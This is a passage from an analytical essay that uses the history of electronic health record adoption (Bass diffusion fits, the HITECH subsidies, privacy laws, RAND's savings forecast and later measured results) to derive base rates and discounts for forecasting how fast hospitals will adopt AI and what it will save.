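The equation also gives the speed of adoption at any moment. In 2011, when *F* is 0.287, imitation contributes 0.58 × 0.287 = 0.166 to the first bracket and outside influence contributes 0.024. Multiplying their sum by the remaining 0.713 gives 0.136, so adoption is rising by nearly 14 percentage points a year. Adoption rises fastest at ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*) = 5.3 years, during 2012.

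The curve fits very well from 2010 on but poorly for 2008, because it starts from zero in 2007 and leaves out the forty years in which El Camino and others were already using such systems. It describes one burst of buying. A forecaster who takes these coefficients as "the EHR rate" and applies them to AI from the release of ChatGPT is assuming that AI's own burst began then.

### The same midpoint with a different curve

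Liang and colleagues also fitted the model to Chinese hospital surveys from 2007 to 2018, in which average adoption rose from 18.6% to 85.3%. The coefficients, a *p* of 0.10 and a *q* of 0.11, were quite different from the American ones. China's curve rises quickly at first and then slows, unlike the American curve, which starts slowly and accelerates.

Putting both pairs into the formula, each counted from its own starting point, gives this:

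| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption after 2 years | 8.5% | about 20% |
| Years to 50% | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Years to 90% | 9 | 14 |

Adoption took the same time to reach half of the population in both countries, but on the fitted curve the stragglers took five years longer in China. A forecast of total output or of the last unconnected hospitals would be off by those five years if it used only the time to half.

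Liang and colleagues credit China's progress to government direction, including the use of EHR adoption in evaluating public hospitals. That is consistent with a high *p*. The low American *p* is surprising, though, because US adoption took off after Congress started paying for it. The explanation is probably that the formula keeps *p* the same every year, so a subsidy that arrives several years into the series can't raise *p* in those years alone. Adoption speeds up as the number of adopters grows, and the fitting procedure attributes that to *q*.

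The Bass fit can't separate the effect of copying between hospitals from that of a federal payment with a start date, so a *q* of 0.58 does not mean that hospitals mainly copied each other. Some did copy. Bronsoler and colleagues describe work by Miller and Tucker in which each additional hospital that adopted an EHR made a neighbour's adoption 7% more likely, with a smaller effect in states with strict privacy laws.

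Kharrazi and colleagues run into the same difficulty. They fitted a separate curve to each HIMSS stage, found that *p* exceeded *q* for Stages 1 to 3, and concluded that federal rewards had played a significant role. But the number of hospitals at Stage 2 peaked in 2007, two years before Congress passed HITECH.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1991 the Institute of Medicine called for paperless health records within ten years. In 2008, seven years after that deadline, only 9.4% of hospitals had a basic EHR with notes.

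President Bush set the next target in April 2004, again with a ten-year deadline. Nextgov's *Study* (2006) gives the goal as EHRs for most Americans by 2014, while researchers at the time treated it as universal adoption. By 2014, 75.5% of hospitals had a basic EHR. That misses a universal target but may well meet a target of "most", though the surveys counted hospitals, not patients. Both this target and the earlier one were statements of ambition, so it is a little unfair to score them as predictions. But both allowed ten years and the results were very different, and the obvious difference is that federal money followed the second.

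Ford, Menachemi and Phillips (2006), in *Predicting the Adoption of Electronic Health Records by Physicians*, used a Bass curve to test the Bush target. They chose practices of ten or fewer doctors because they expected these to adopt last. They had one data point for each year from 2001 to 2003, and the 2003 figure, 18.3%, was the average of four surveys. Estimating the curve's two coefficients left only one spare observation for checking its fit.

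They forecast that adoption would level off around 2024, at 90% in the best estimate, 95% in the optimistic scenario and 87% in the conservative one. They made the optimistic and conservative scenarios by adding and subtracting the standard deviation of the survey results, so the eight-point range accounts only for noise in the surveys.

*The Evolution of Health Information Technology* reports that physicians' EHR use rose 61 percentage points between 2008 and 2021. Bronsoler and colleagues put it below 20% before HITECH, which implies a little under 80% in 2021, three years before the forecast's end date. That compares reasonably well with the conservative scenario, but the figure covers all office-based physicians, not just the slower small practices, and the series switches to the looser certified measure in 2014. The whole rise also happened with the help of a subsidy that Ford and colleagues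 had not assumed. Without the subsidy, their forecast would probably have been much too optimistic.

The early surveys seem to have overstated adoption. If 18% of small-practice physicians really used EHRs in 2003, the share should have been well above 20% by 2008. Ford and colleagues had warned that doctors with electronic billing or scheduling might have reported those systems as EHRs, and that enthusiasts were more likely to reply. They also warned that adoption might jump rather than follow a smooth curve.

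Eric Ford also worked on the 2018 forecast by Kharrazi and colleagues, which used HIMSS data from 2006 to 2014 to project as far as 2035. The number of hospitals at each stage rises, then falls as they move on.

| HIMSS stage | What the hospital has | Year the stage peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lacks a laboratory, pharmacy or radiology system | 2007 or earlier |
| 1 | All three systems | 2007 or earlier |
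| 2 | One data store where physicians can see all orders and results | 2007 |
| 3 | Electronic clinical documentation in at least one inpatient service | 2011 |
| 4 | Order entry by clinicians, with decision support | 2014 |
| 5 | Digital images in place of all film | 2019 (forecast) |
| 6 | Structured physicians' notes in at least one area, and bar-code checks on drugs | 2026 (forecast) |
| 7 | No paper charts, and records it can readily share with other providers | None by 2035 (forecast) |

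The near-term part of this forecast has held up, though if anything it was too slow. Kharrazi and colleagues expected most hospitals to be at Stage 5 or above by 2020, and Liang and colleagues report that about 74% were there by the end of 2017. The prediction that drew attention was that most hospitals would not reach Stage 7 until 2035, with more than 2,200 still at Stage 6.

That prediction rested on very little evidence. So few hospitals had reached Stages 6 and 7 by 2014 that Kharrazi and colleagues declined to interpret the coefficients for them. For Stage 7 the fit gave a *p* of 0.026 and a *q* of 0.001, which implies that hospitals learn almost nothing from each other's success. In the plain Bass formula, those values put the halfway point about 26 years after the start. The forecast also assumed no new federal incentives and no dramatic advance in technology, such as effective natural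 language processing or artificial intelligence. Hospitals now have both, so a wrong Stage 7 date would be weak evidence against the method.

### Why fitted curves fail

Early data hardly constrain the ceiling. Suppose a forecaster in early 2011 had ASTP's figures for 2008, 2009 and 2010, which were 9.4%, 12.2% and 15.6%. Since adoption was already under way, the forecaster can set *p* to zero, leaving a curve driven by imitation alone. A curve with a ceiling of 100% and a *q* of 0.29 passes within 0.2 points of all three figures, and so does one with a ceiling of 30% and a *q* of 0.43. No survey with a 60% response rate could distinguish the two curves over those years. The first gives 44% for 2015 and the second gives 27%, while the true figure was 83.8%.

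The ceiling also depends on which organizations are counted. In 2015, 84% of general hospitals had a basic EHR, against 55% of children's hospitals and 15% of psychiatric hospitals, which could not receive the federal payments. A curve fitted to general hospitals therefore has the wrong ceiling for hospitals as a whole. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to fit a curve to software companies and apply it to the whole economy.

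Forecasters often borrow coefficients from comparable goods when a product has no track record. Ford and colleagues list, for example, a *q* of 0.51 for ultrasound and 0.74 for mammography, and a *p* of 0.12 for personal computers and 0.14 for calculators. But doctors who bought an ultrasound machine could keep working much as before, whereas Ford and colleagues thought EHRs were more like electric motors in factories, which required whole industries to reorganise. Most of the forecast depends on which comparison is chosen, so that choice needs more justification than the arithmetic.

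New policy can break a trend even when a curve fits the earlier data perfectly. The two curves fitted to the 2008 to 2010 surveys missed the 2015 figure by about 40 and 57 percentage points, probably because of the federal payments. However, Dranove and colleagues, using a looser measure, estimate that HITECH brought adoption forward by only about two years. The size of the apparent break also depends on the measure, because a definition that half of hospitals already met in 2008 had much less room to jump than one that 9.4% met.

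Products also change while they spread. Kharrazi and colleagues found hospitals skipping stages, and one of their explanations is that vendors had begun to sell several stages' worth of functions in one package. Federal certification also made vendors include whole sets of functions. A hospital that bought an EHR in 2013 got a different product from a hospital that bought one in 2006, but a single curve counts the two purchases as the same.

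AI products change much more often than EHRs did. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months and apparently took roughly another year to gain the next 100 million, so a curve fitted to the first two months would have greatly overestimated growth over that year. A curve fitted to nearly a year of data on the thinking models could just as easily have erred in the opposite direction, putting their ceiling at around 1% of daily users. Once GPT-5 was choosing the model, the old series no longer measured users' decisions to adopt.

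## Subtracting the effect of subsidies, penalties and law

A curve fitted to US hospitals between 2008 and 2015 reflects both how many hospitals would buy the software at full price under ordinary rules and the effect of policy, which can be a payment, a penalty or a law that makes adoption harder. The Bass model cannot separate the two, so a forecaster who applies that curve to AI is also assuming, perhaps without noticing, a federal payment programme for AI.

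To subtract HITECH's effect, the forecaster has to estimate how many hospitals would have adopted EHRs without it. Two research teams have tried. One credits the law with most of the growth after 2010, and the other estimates that it brought adoption forward by about two years.

### How HITECH worked

Congress passed HITECH in February 2009 as part of the economic stimulus, and the payments began in 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act* sets out the formula. Each hospital started with a base of $2 million and earned another $200 for every discharge from the 1,150th to the 23,000th. Medicare multiplied the total by its own share of the hospital's patients. It paid the full amount in the first year, 75% in the second, 50% in the third and 25% in the fourth. For a hospital with 10,000 discharges and a Medicare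 share of 45%, the first payment was

($2,000,000 + $200 × 8,851) × 0.45 = about $1.7 million

and the four payments together came to about $4.2 million. Medicaid used a similar formula, and a hospital could collect from both programmes. Dranove and colleagues calculate that the average independent hospital without an advanced system could expect $5.3 million in all, while such a system cost at least $10 million to install and run. The law covered perhaps half the bill.

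To earn the money, a hospital had to pass the "meaningful use" tests every year. For example, its clinicians had to order drugs electronically for more than 30% of patients on medication. The hospital also had to exchange health information electronically and report quality measures. Critics cited in *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals* called this a "check the box" programme because it rewarded processes and did not require better outcomes.

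Medicare normally raises its hospital rates each year. It penalized hospitals that failed the tests by withholding a quarter of the rise in fiscal 2015, half in 2016 and three quarters from 2017. If the normal rise was 2%, such a hospital got 1.5%, then 1%, then 0.5%.

Before the law passed, the Congressional Budget Office (2009), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected penalties to exceed bonuses from 2018. It estimated that an early version would have a net cost of $30 billion up to 2019, and its estimate for the final law was $32.7 billion. The government paid out more, $38 billion in total, with $21.8 billion going to hospitals and $16.2 billion to office-based providers (Everson, Rubin and Friedman, 2020, *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH*). About 98% of eligible hospitals took part, compared with 60% of eligible office-based providers.

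### Hospitals that could not claim

HITECH excluded some hospitals from its payments, which gives researchers a comparison group. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones. According to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year from 2008 to 2010 and by 14.2 points a year from 2011 to 2015. Among ineligible hospitals, it rose by 0.1 and 3.3 points a year over the same periods.

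A difference-in-differences estimate takes the change in the first group and subtracts the change in the second, on the theory that the second group shows what would have happened anyway:

(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 11.0 − 3.2 = 7.8 points a year

Over five years this adds up to 39 points. ASTP reports that 15.6% of hospitals had a basic EHR in 2010. Starting from that level, eligible hospitals would have gained 6.4 points a year without the law and reached about 48% in 2015. The actual figure was 83.8%.

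The estimate assumes that, without HITECH, adoption in the two groups would have sped up by the same number of percentage points. That is doubtful because the groups were different kinds of institution. HITECH paid only short-term acute care hospitals, and ASPE, the planning office of the federal health department, lists long-term, post-acute and behavioural health providers among those left out. The excluded providers had hardly begun to adopt, and growth at the bottom of an S-shaped curve is slow whatever the policy. Eligible hospitals had already reached the part of the curve where growth speeds up even without subsidies.

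The bias is small. The imitation-only curve, which assumes no subsidy and is fitted to the 2008 to 2010 surveys, reaches 44% in 2015, close to the 48% implied by the comparison group. The version with the 30% ceiling reaches only 27%, so HITECH could have had a larger effect.

The method also assumes that the law did not affect ineligible hospitals. The true effect is larger than 7.8 points if the law led vendors to build better products that ineligible hospitals also bought, and smaller if vendors were too busy with subsidised customers to serve anyone else.

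### Hospitals that could claim more

Dranove and colleagues compared eligible hospitals with each other, since the payment formula gave some much more than others relative to their operating costs. If the money mattered, adoption should have sped up most where the payments were largest. The size of a hospital's future payment made no difference to changes in its likelihood of adopting from 2006 to 2008, but in 2009 and 2010 a first-year payment worth 1% of a hospital's operating costs raised its chance of adopting in a given year by about 12%.

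For the average independent hospital, the payments raised the yearly chance of adoption by about 70%, though the uncertainty range extends down to 22%. Adoption by this measure rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. The model estimates that without the payments it would have been 67% in 2011 and reached 77% by 2013.

Each additional adopter cost the government about $48 million, because it also paid hospitals that would have adopted anyway. Payments averaged $6.2 million per adopting hospital, and only 10 of every 77 adopters adopted because of the law, so the cost per additional adopter was $6.2 million × 77/10.

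| Estimate | What counts as adoption | With HITECH | Without HITECH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dranove and colleagues | A contract for order entry or physicians' notes | 77% in 2011 | 67% in 2011 |
| Adler-Milstein and Jha, applied to ASTP's 2010 figure | A basic EHR | 87% in 2015 | 48% in 2015 |
| Congressional Budget Office's forecast | A system that qualifies for payment | 70% in 2019 | 45% in 2019 |

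### Why the estimates differ

Most of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Dranove and colleagues dated adoption from the year a hospital signed a contract for either of two functions, while the other study counted a hospital only once it had the ten functions of a basic EHR in use. A hospital that signed in 2007 and finished in 2012 would therefore be an early adopter in the first study, but the second would credit its adoption to HITECH.

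Many hospitals were in that position. Everson and colleagues found in the 2008 survey that the average hospital already had 5.8 of the ten functions, and the most common number was eight. Hospitals usually lacked electronic drug orders and physicians' notes, which they tended to adopt last. A hospital that went from eight functions to ten counted as a new adopter, so some of the hospitals that HITECH appeared to bring in were finishing a project they had already started. Allowing for mistakes in the survey answers, Everson and colleagues estimate that up to 30% of hospitals may have had a basic EHR in 2008.

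The two studies also covered different periods and hospitals. Dranove and colleagues used data only up to 2011, the first year of payments and four years before the penalties. They left out critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, and hospitals that belonged to larger systems.

Their method also misses any effect that HITECH had on all hospitals equally. Between 2006 and 2008, 9.6% of the independent hospitals still without an advanced system signed up for one each year. At that pace, adoption would have reached about 62% in 2011, but the model's estimate without HITECH is 67%, which requires a pace of about 14% a year. Adoption may have sped up without the law, or hospitals may have been responding to the threat of penalties or a general belief that paper records were finished, both of which would be partly due to the law. Counting the whole difference as an effect of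 HITECH raises the law's estimated effect from 10 percentage points to about 15.

HITECH seems to have saved more time on the ten-function measure. Without the law, hospitals gaining 6.4 points a year would have reached 83.8% in about 2021, six years later than they did. The law therefore probably brought the signing of contracts forward by two or three years and the completion of the systems by about six.

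Other countries provide a rough check on the 6.4 points a year. Liang and colleagues cite figures showing that hospital adoption rose by about 2.9 points a year in Germany between 2007 and 2017, 5.3 in Japanese public hospitals between 2008 and 2014, and 8.6 in South Korea between 2010 and 2015. The definitions differ and these governments had policies too, but 6.4 falls within that range.

### Law as a brake

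Policy can also slow adoption. Miller and Tucker (2008), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, studied 2,910 hospitals up to 2005, when about half the states had laws that restricted hospitals from disclosing patient information without the patient's express permission. They estimate that these laws cut EHR adoption by 24%.

Their explanation is that an EHR is worth more when nearby hospitals have one too, because the hospitals can exchange records. The 7% boost that an adopting hospital gave to adoption by its neighbours appeared only in states without the privacy laws. As a test, they looked at stand-alone monitoring systems for intensive care, whose data hospitals rarely share. The privacy laws had no statistically significant effect on adoption of those systems, although the estimate was imprecise.

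The 24% depends heavily on the method. In a simple comparison, hospitals in states with privacy laws were slightly more likely to have an EHR. Miller and Tucker suspected that richer or better-educated states both pass privacy laws and buy more technology. They therefore used only the variation in the laws predicted by residents' taste for privacy, measured by sign-ups to the national Do Not Call list and opposition to a federal identity-card law. The effect then turned negative, but was significant only at the 10% level. If privacy-minded states differ in other ways that affect hospitals, the estimate is wrong.

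The 24% is a relative reduction, so a state where 45% of hospitals would have adopted ends up with about 34%. That is a delay of roughly a year and a half on the imitation-only curve. A later paper by Miller and Tucker, *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology* (2011), found that hospitals were one-third less likely to adopt EHRs under certain state rules on electronic evidence in lawsuits. A hospital's lawyers may prefer not to have a detailed record of who did what and when. AI systems that log their work could meet the same reluctance.

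### Money and authority in England

The English programme had more central control than HITECH and still failed at its main task. The government launched the National Programme for IT in 2002, and its budget reached £11.4 billion. The National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011) describes how the health department awarded four suppliers five ten-year contracts, worth about £5 billion in total. Each supplier covered one or two regions and was to deliver detailed care records to every hospital trust there by the end of 2007 and finish adding functions by 2010.

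The department later moved the deadline to 2015/16. In 2011 the National Audit Office concluded that the programme would not give every patient an electronic record and that the £2.7 billion already spent on care records was not value for money. Margaret Hodge, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the programme, said the attempt to build a one-size-fits-all system had "proven to be unworkable", according to UK Parliament's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011). That September the government announced it would break up the programme.

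Some of the other parts worked. In 2013 the health department forecast lifetime benefits of £10.7 billion and costs of £9.8 billion, though the National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement* found "very considerable uncertainty" about whether the benefits would be achieved.

The American law paid hospitals that chose their own systems and could show they were using them, while the English department bought systems on the hospitals' behalf. That difference probably explains much of the contrast, though two countries are too few to prove it. The size of a government's budget is therefore a poor measure of how much it speeds adoption. Forecasters should not assume that a national AI programme that buys licences centrally will speed adoption as much as HITECH did.

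### A base rate for AI

No programme like HITECH exists for AI. Perez (2026), in *AI, the healthcare industry's private-sector-led revolution*, notes that the US government is not paying providers to adopt AI, partly because Medicare's budget is under pressure and partly because the administration prefers to reduce regulation. EHR adoption before 2009 is therefore a better guide to AI's speed than the faster adoption that followed.

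If 9.6% of the remaining hospitals sign a contract each year, the base rate from the independent hospitals in Dranove and colleagues' study, half of them will have signed in about seven years. At the 14% rate the model estimates without HITECH, that would take four and a half years, and at the actual rate of about 24% from 2009 to 2011, two and a half. A forecaster with no other information about hospital AI might start by assuming that half of the remaining hospitals will sign a contract in five to seven years and that wide use will take longer.

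If AI spreads much faster than this without a subsidy, that is evidence of stronger demand than EHRs had. Perez cites a survey in which 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI built into their EHR in 2024. But that figure comes from a yes-or-no question, and 73% of hospitals said yes when the American Hospital Association asked in 2008 whether they had a full or partial EHR.

AI is spreading through hospitals faster today partly because the 2009 HITECH subsidies paid for the electronic records that AI tools read and write. Investors may also be subsidizing AI by funding prices below cost, and that support could end.

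### Billing revenue as a hidden subsidy

One objection is that EHRs never had an unsubsidised period. Better documentation lets a hospital bill for more, and Medicare pays much of the bill, so public money may have been encouraging adoption long before 2009. Bronsoler and colleagues cite work by the economist Leila Agha in which spending on Medicare patients was 4% higher four years after a hospital adopted health IT. If a hospital with $50 million a year in Medicare revenue kept a gain of that size, it would receive an extra $2 million a year with no end date, and each year's gain would be about the same as the average hospital's first HITECH payment.

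The timing is a reason not to give billing too much weight. Hospitals could already earn this money in 2008, yet few had finished installing an EHR. Either they did not expect the gain or it did not cover the cost and disruption. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which is funded by a government budget instead of a payment for each stay, was among the earliest adopters. England also lacked fee for service, but its attempt to adopt EHRs failed, so the evidence from health systems without a billing incentive is mixed.

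The pre-2009 curve includes any boost that billing gave to adoption, so it suits AI that writes clinical notes or assigns billing codes. That boost depends on how readily payers accept higher bills, though. Bronsoler and colleagues describe a study of four states in which patients' recorded severity rose after hospitals adopted order entry, but only in hospitals outside a Medicare programme that audits inflated bills. Schools and factories have no insurer that pays more for fuller records, so the hospital base rate is probably too fast for them on this count.

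## Comparing predicted savings with measured results

Forecasters need to estimate how much a technology will save hospitals as well as when hospitals will adopt it. In 2005 a team at RAND, a policy research organisation, calculated that EHRs could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. Economists have since studied thousands of hospitals and found little change in productivity, fewer deaths among some very sick patients and no clear fall in spending.

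### How RAND reached $81 billion

Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care*, built their estimate one kind of cost at a time. For each cost that an EHR might reduce, they calculated

saving in year *t* = *s* × *B* × *N* × (*p*ₜ − *p*₂₀₀₄)

*B* is what one hospital or physician spends on the item each year, *s* is the share of it that an EHR saves, and *N* is the number of hospitals or physicians in the country. The term in brackets is the rise in adoption since 2004. *Technical Executive Summary in Support of Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform* (Bigelow, Fonkych and Girosi, 2005) gives the example of a physician who spends $7,000 a year on having notes typed up. If an EHR halves that cost, it saves $3,500, and the formula scales this saving up to the whole country.

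The team assumed that adoption would reach 90% over fifteen years. At that level, efficiency savings would be $77.4 billion a year, including $57.1 billion in hospitals. Avoiding harmful drug reactions would save about $4.5 billion more, for a total of just over $81 billion. They thought better prevention and management of chronic disease could eventually double that.

Other totals circulate because the same paper also adds up fifteen years of savings and subtracts the cost of the systems. Hospitals would save $468.5 billion and spend $98 billion, a net gain of about $371 billion. Physician practices would save $159 billion and spend $17 billion, a net gain of $142 billion. The two net gains add up to $513 billion, but the paper's subtitle gives them as "$142–$371 billion", which looks like a range. Bronsoler and colleagues repeat it as a range, and Agha (2011), in *Essays on Health Economics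 and Technology Adoption*, quotes it as a saving per year.

### Evidence from successful hospitals

The team took most of the inputs from government and industry statistics but had to search the literature for *s*. Shorter hospital stays account for $34.7 billion of the $77.4 billion, and the $34.7 billion is based on three hospitals. A randomised trial at a large public hospital found that stays became 10.5% shorter. A before-and-after comparison at an academic centre found 5.1%, and a trade magazine reported 30% at a large teaching hospital. The simple average is 15.2%, or 7.8% without the magazine's figure. If the team weighted the three equally, the magazine's figure added about $17 billion a year to the estimate.

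The evidence on nurses' time, the second-largest item at $13.7 billion, was even thinner. It came from a ten-bed intensive care unit, a second-hand report on Norwegian hospitals and the opinions of industry experts. For typing costs, a much smaller item, four of the eleven savings figures came from software vendors' websites, and three of those four were 100%.

Hillestad and colleagues also treated studies that found no benefit or found harm as probable cases of poor implementation. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that they took their benefit data from the literature on successes, because it seemed too pessimistic to assume that "failures are forever". This is a reasonable way to estimate potential benefits, and the 2005 paper states explicitly that its figures describe what could happen if hospitals used connected systems effectively. But it has a serious flaw as a forecast, because *s*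 comes from hospitals where the software worked, while *N* counts all hospitals.

The sponsors included Cerner, which sells EHRs, and four other companies with an interest in the market, though an independent committee guided the work. In the September 2005 briefing *Can Information Technology Transform Health Care*, Hillestad summarised the result as about $77 billion a year in potential savings against costs of about $10 billion, and added that the government should act now.

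### Sidorov's objection and RAND's second look

Jaan Sidorov, a physician at Geisinger Medical Center in Pennsylvania, replied in 2006. Broder's *New research questions care, cost benefits of EHRs* reports that Sidorov thought EHRs alone were unlikely to lower the national health bill, and that patients would end up paying for the software through higher bills. According to *When Frist and Clinton agree*, a column in the medical marketing magazine MM&M, he also asked why practices with computers had not cut their fees if, as advocates said, they saved $13,000 per physician a year.

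His question exposes a gap in the RAND calculation. A practice that spends less on typing saves money, but the patient or insurer saves nothing until the practice charges less. Hillestad and colleagues expected the savings to reach payers in the long run, including $23 billion a year for Medicare, and recognised that hospitals and physicians would typically lose revenue as a result. They did not estimate how likely providers were to accept this. According to KFF Health News' *CBO Finds Health Information Technology Unlikely To Generate Significant Savings*, Peter Orszag, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, also doubted that the technology could cut costs by itself.

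RAND's *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information* (Kellermann and Jones, 2013) compared the conditions set in the 2005 analysis with what had happened. Only 27% of hospitals and 40% of physicians had even a basic EHR. Most systems could not exchange data with each other, few were easy for clinicians to use, and fee for service still dominated. National health spending had risen from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion. Kellermann and Jones concluded that the 2005 analysis was sound and that the benefits should arrive once the conditions were met. RAND's press release, *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information* (2013), likewise attributes the shortfall to the design of the systems and providers' failure to change how they worked.

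The later RAND team was right that it was too early to judge savings that depended on 90% adoption, although the 2005 schedule already projected savings of $59 billion a year by the tenth year. The rise in total spending is also weak evidence against the estimate, since the predicted $81 billion is only about 3% of $2.8 trillion. But the team's defence makes the original estimate almost impossible to refute, because any shortfall can be blamed on an unmet condition. A forecaster has to ask how likely the conditions are to be met, and neither RAND team gave a probability.

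### High returns on a small budget

*The Impact of Health Information Technology on Hospital Productivity* (Lee, McCullough and Town, 2012) covers 309 California hospitals from 1997 to 2007. California law requires hospitals to report their IT spending in unusual detail. The average hospital's stock of IT capital grew by 220% over the period and its spending on IT staff by 213%. Value added, which is revenue minus the cost of supplies and other purchased inputs, grew by 156%.

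Lee and colleagues describe IT's contribution both as about 6% of the growth in value added and as a rise in output of about 6%. Either way, IT accounted for less than a tenth of the growth. Nearly all of the rest came from employing more staff and using more ordinary capital. Multi-factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of inputs does not explain, rose by 2.0% in ten years.

Yet the same study found high returns. At the median, an extra dollar of IT capital brought in $1.04 after its own costs, and an extra dollar spent on IT staff brought in $0.73. Both findings can be true because IT was a small part of the hospital. In 2007 the average hospital had $9.6 million of IT capital and $214 million of value added. If it doubled its IT capital, at $1.04 per new dollar it would gain about $10 million, or less than 5% of value added. Returns diminish as spending grows, so Lee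 and colleagues estimated the gain at under 2%.

The returns may be overstated, because the hospitals' accounts do not show spending on training and on reorganising work around the new systems. Lee and colleagues tested for this and judged the bias to be small. Value added is also an imperfect measure of a hospital's output, because it rises when a hospital bills more thoroughly and misses better care that nobody pays extra for.

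If EHRs had saved as much of nurses' time as RAND assumed, hospitals could have treated more patients with the same staff, or the same number of patients with fewer staff. But productivity hardly changed, and Bronsoler and colleagues report that Agha found no effect on hospitals' demand for labour. RAND's estimate for physicians included a 15% loss of output in the first three months and none afterwards, so it left out doctors who would keep spending longer on a screen than they had on paper. One example is the vascular surgeon in the MM&M column, who felt that typing in patient data had made him a very expensive secretary.

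### Spending and survival

Leila Agha studied whether hospital IT shortened stays, which was RAND's largest predicted saving. She used Medicare claims from 1998 to 2005, covering 2.5 million admissions at about 3,900 hospitals, to compare each hospital's patients before and after it adopted EHRs or decision support. She allowed for different trends in each state and among the hospitals that adopted. In the 2011 version of her paper, she found no significant change in length of stay.

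In the published version of *The effects of health information technology on the costs and quality*, Agha (2014) reports that billed charges were 1.3% higher after adoption, just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. She found no savings even five years later. The 4% rise that Bronsoler and colleagues quote from her work is in spending over the year after a hospital stay.

She also found little effect on deaths, estimating a fall of 0.03 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.36 points to a rise of 0.30. That interval includes a worthwhile benefit, and McCullough, Parente and Town (2013), in *Health Information Technology and Patient Outcomes*, found one when they analysed severely ill patients separately.

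The study covered more than 6.6 million Medicare admissions between 2002 and 2007 for heart failure, coronary artery disease, pneumonia and heart attacks. Heart attacks served as a control because staff have to treat them too quickly for a better record to make much difference. Adopting an EHR did not benefit the typical patient with any of the four conditions. Among the most severely ill, it reduced deaths in every group except heart attack patients. The clearest gains were among pneumonia patients whose care involved several specialties or a lot of clinical information. Averaged over all heart failure, coronary artery disease and pneumonia patients, a hospital that adopted both an EHR and order entry had about 200 fewer deaths per 100,000 admissions, or 0.2 percentage points. This is well inside Agha's interval, so the two studies' results are consistent.

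Miller and Tucker found a larger effect among newborns. Their 2011 study of US births from 1995 to 2006, summarised by Bronsoler and colleagues, found that a 10% increase in EHR adoption reduced neonatal deaths by 3%. The estimate was larger but less precise when they used only the changes in adoption that followed from state privacy laws. Their earlier estimate of how much those laws slowed adoption varied with the method, so the 3% is less certain than the result for very sick adults.

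| Item | RAND's estimate at 90% adoption | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | $34.7 billion a year saved | No significant change (Agha) |
| Nurses' time | $13.7 billion a year saved | No change in hospitals' demand for labour (Agha) |
| Harmful drug events in hospital | 200,000 a year avoided | Little change among Medicare patients (Agha) |
| Medicare's spending | About $23 billion a year lower | Billed charges 1.3% higher (Agha) |

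The table compares systems of roughly the same generation, because RAND took its percentages from work published between 1987 and 2004 and most of the measured results predate HITECH. The main difference is the choice of hospitals. The results may not hold for newer software, since Bronsoler and colleagues describe a study of 2008 to 2013 in which extra EHR functions reduced deaths after some years.

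The medical literature shows the same pattern. In the most recent of the four reviews Bronsoler and colleagues examined, 30 of 37 papers found significant benefits and none found harm. Economists who compared many hospitals found smaller effects. McCullough and colleagues point out that the favourable studies mostly follow large academic centres before and after they adopt IT, and these centres are likely to have more skilled staff and more support than most hospitals.

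Bronsoler and colleagues conclude that health IT improves care and lowers costs, but that the effects so far are modest, slow to appear and very uneven. They describe the evidence on spending alone as more mixed. The National Academy of Medicine's *Information Technology Interoperability and Use for Better Care and Evidence* found that no study had shown a favourable overall effect across the industry.

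### Did EHRs make care more expensive?

Researchers disagree about whether EHRs led hospitals to bill for more. The evidence that they did comes from Agha, who found higher charges, and from the four-state study of order entry by Ganju and colleagues, in which recorded severity rose only at hospitals outside Medicare's audits. But a 2014 study by Adler-Milstein and Jha, cited by Bronsoler and colleagues, compared adopters with similar hospitals over four years and found no significant effect on severity or spending.

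Lee and Choi (2021), in *Improved efficiency of coding systems with health information technology*, followed 309 California hospitals from 2009 to 2015. Hospitals with more health IT had a lower case-mix index, which is the average payment weight of a hospital's patients. Lee and Choi attribute this to better coding.

Some of this disagreement may be only apparent. If billing rises only at hospitals that escape audits, a study that averages over all hospitals could easily find no increase. A rise of 1.3% is also hard to detect. Agha's study covered 2.5 million admissions and its result still fell just short of significance, so a null result from fewer hospitals or fewer years does not rule out an effect of that size. A higher severity score can reflect either inflated billing or correct billing for conditions that paper charts used to miss.

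Spending can also rise without any change in coding. Danny McCormick of Harvard and his colleagues concluded that computerised records may encourage doctors to order expensive tests more often, according to Harvard Medical School's *Digital records may not cut health costs, study cautions*. A forecaster doesn't need to settle the dispute, because none of these studies shows the fall in payers' spending that RAND described. The sensible starting estimate for the first five years is therefore no change in spending, with a rise of a few percent about as likely as a small fall.

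### Discounting a forecast of AI savings

The hospital record suggests a simple correction to any forecast that starts from what a technology could save:

net saving = potential saving × share adopted × share realised − rise in bills

The share realised is the fraction of potential savings that an average adopter achieves and that reaches whoever pays. RAND's $81 billion is an estimate of potential savings at 90% adoption. It implicitly sets the share realised at 100% and the rise in bills at zero.

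In 2023 Nikhil Sahni, David Cutler and two colleagues made a similar forecast for AI, in the paper that Chan's comment on AI and health spending answered. They estimated that wider use of AI could cut US health spending by 5% to 10%, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars, within five years and using technology that already existed. RAND's $77 billion was a little under 4% of the $2 trillion the country spent on health in 2005, so even the low end of the new estimate is a larger share.

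If 9.6% to 14% of the remaining organisations adopt each year, as hospitals did with EHRs before any subsidy, 40% to 53% will have adopted after five years. The share realised is a matter of judgement. Agha's result for length of stay suggests a figure near zero, while the returns in California suggest something higher, so a quarter is fairly generous. That gives

5% × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.5% of health spending

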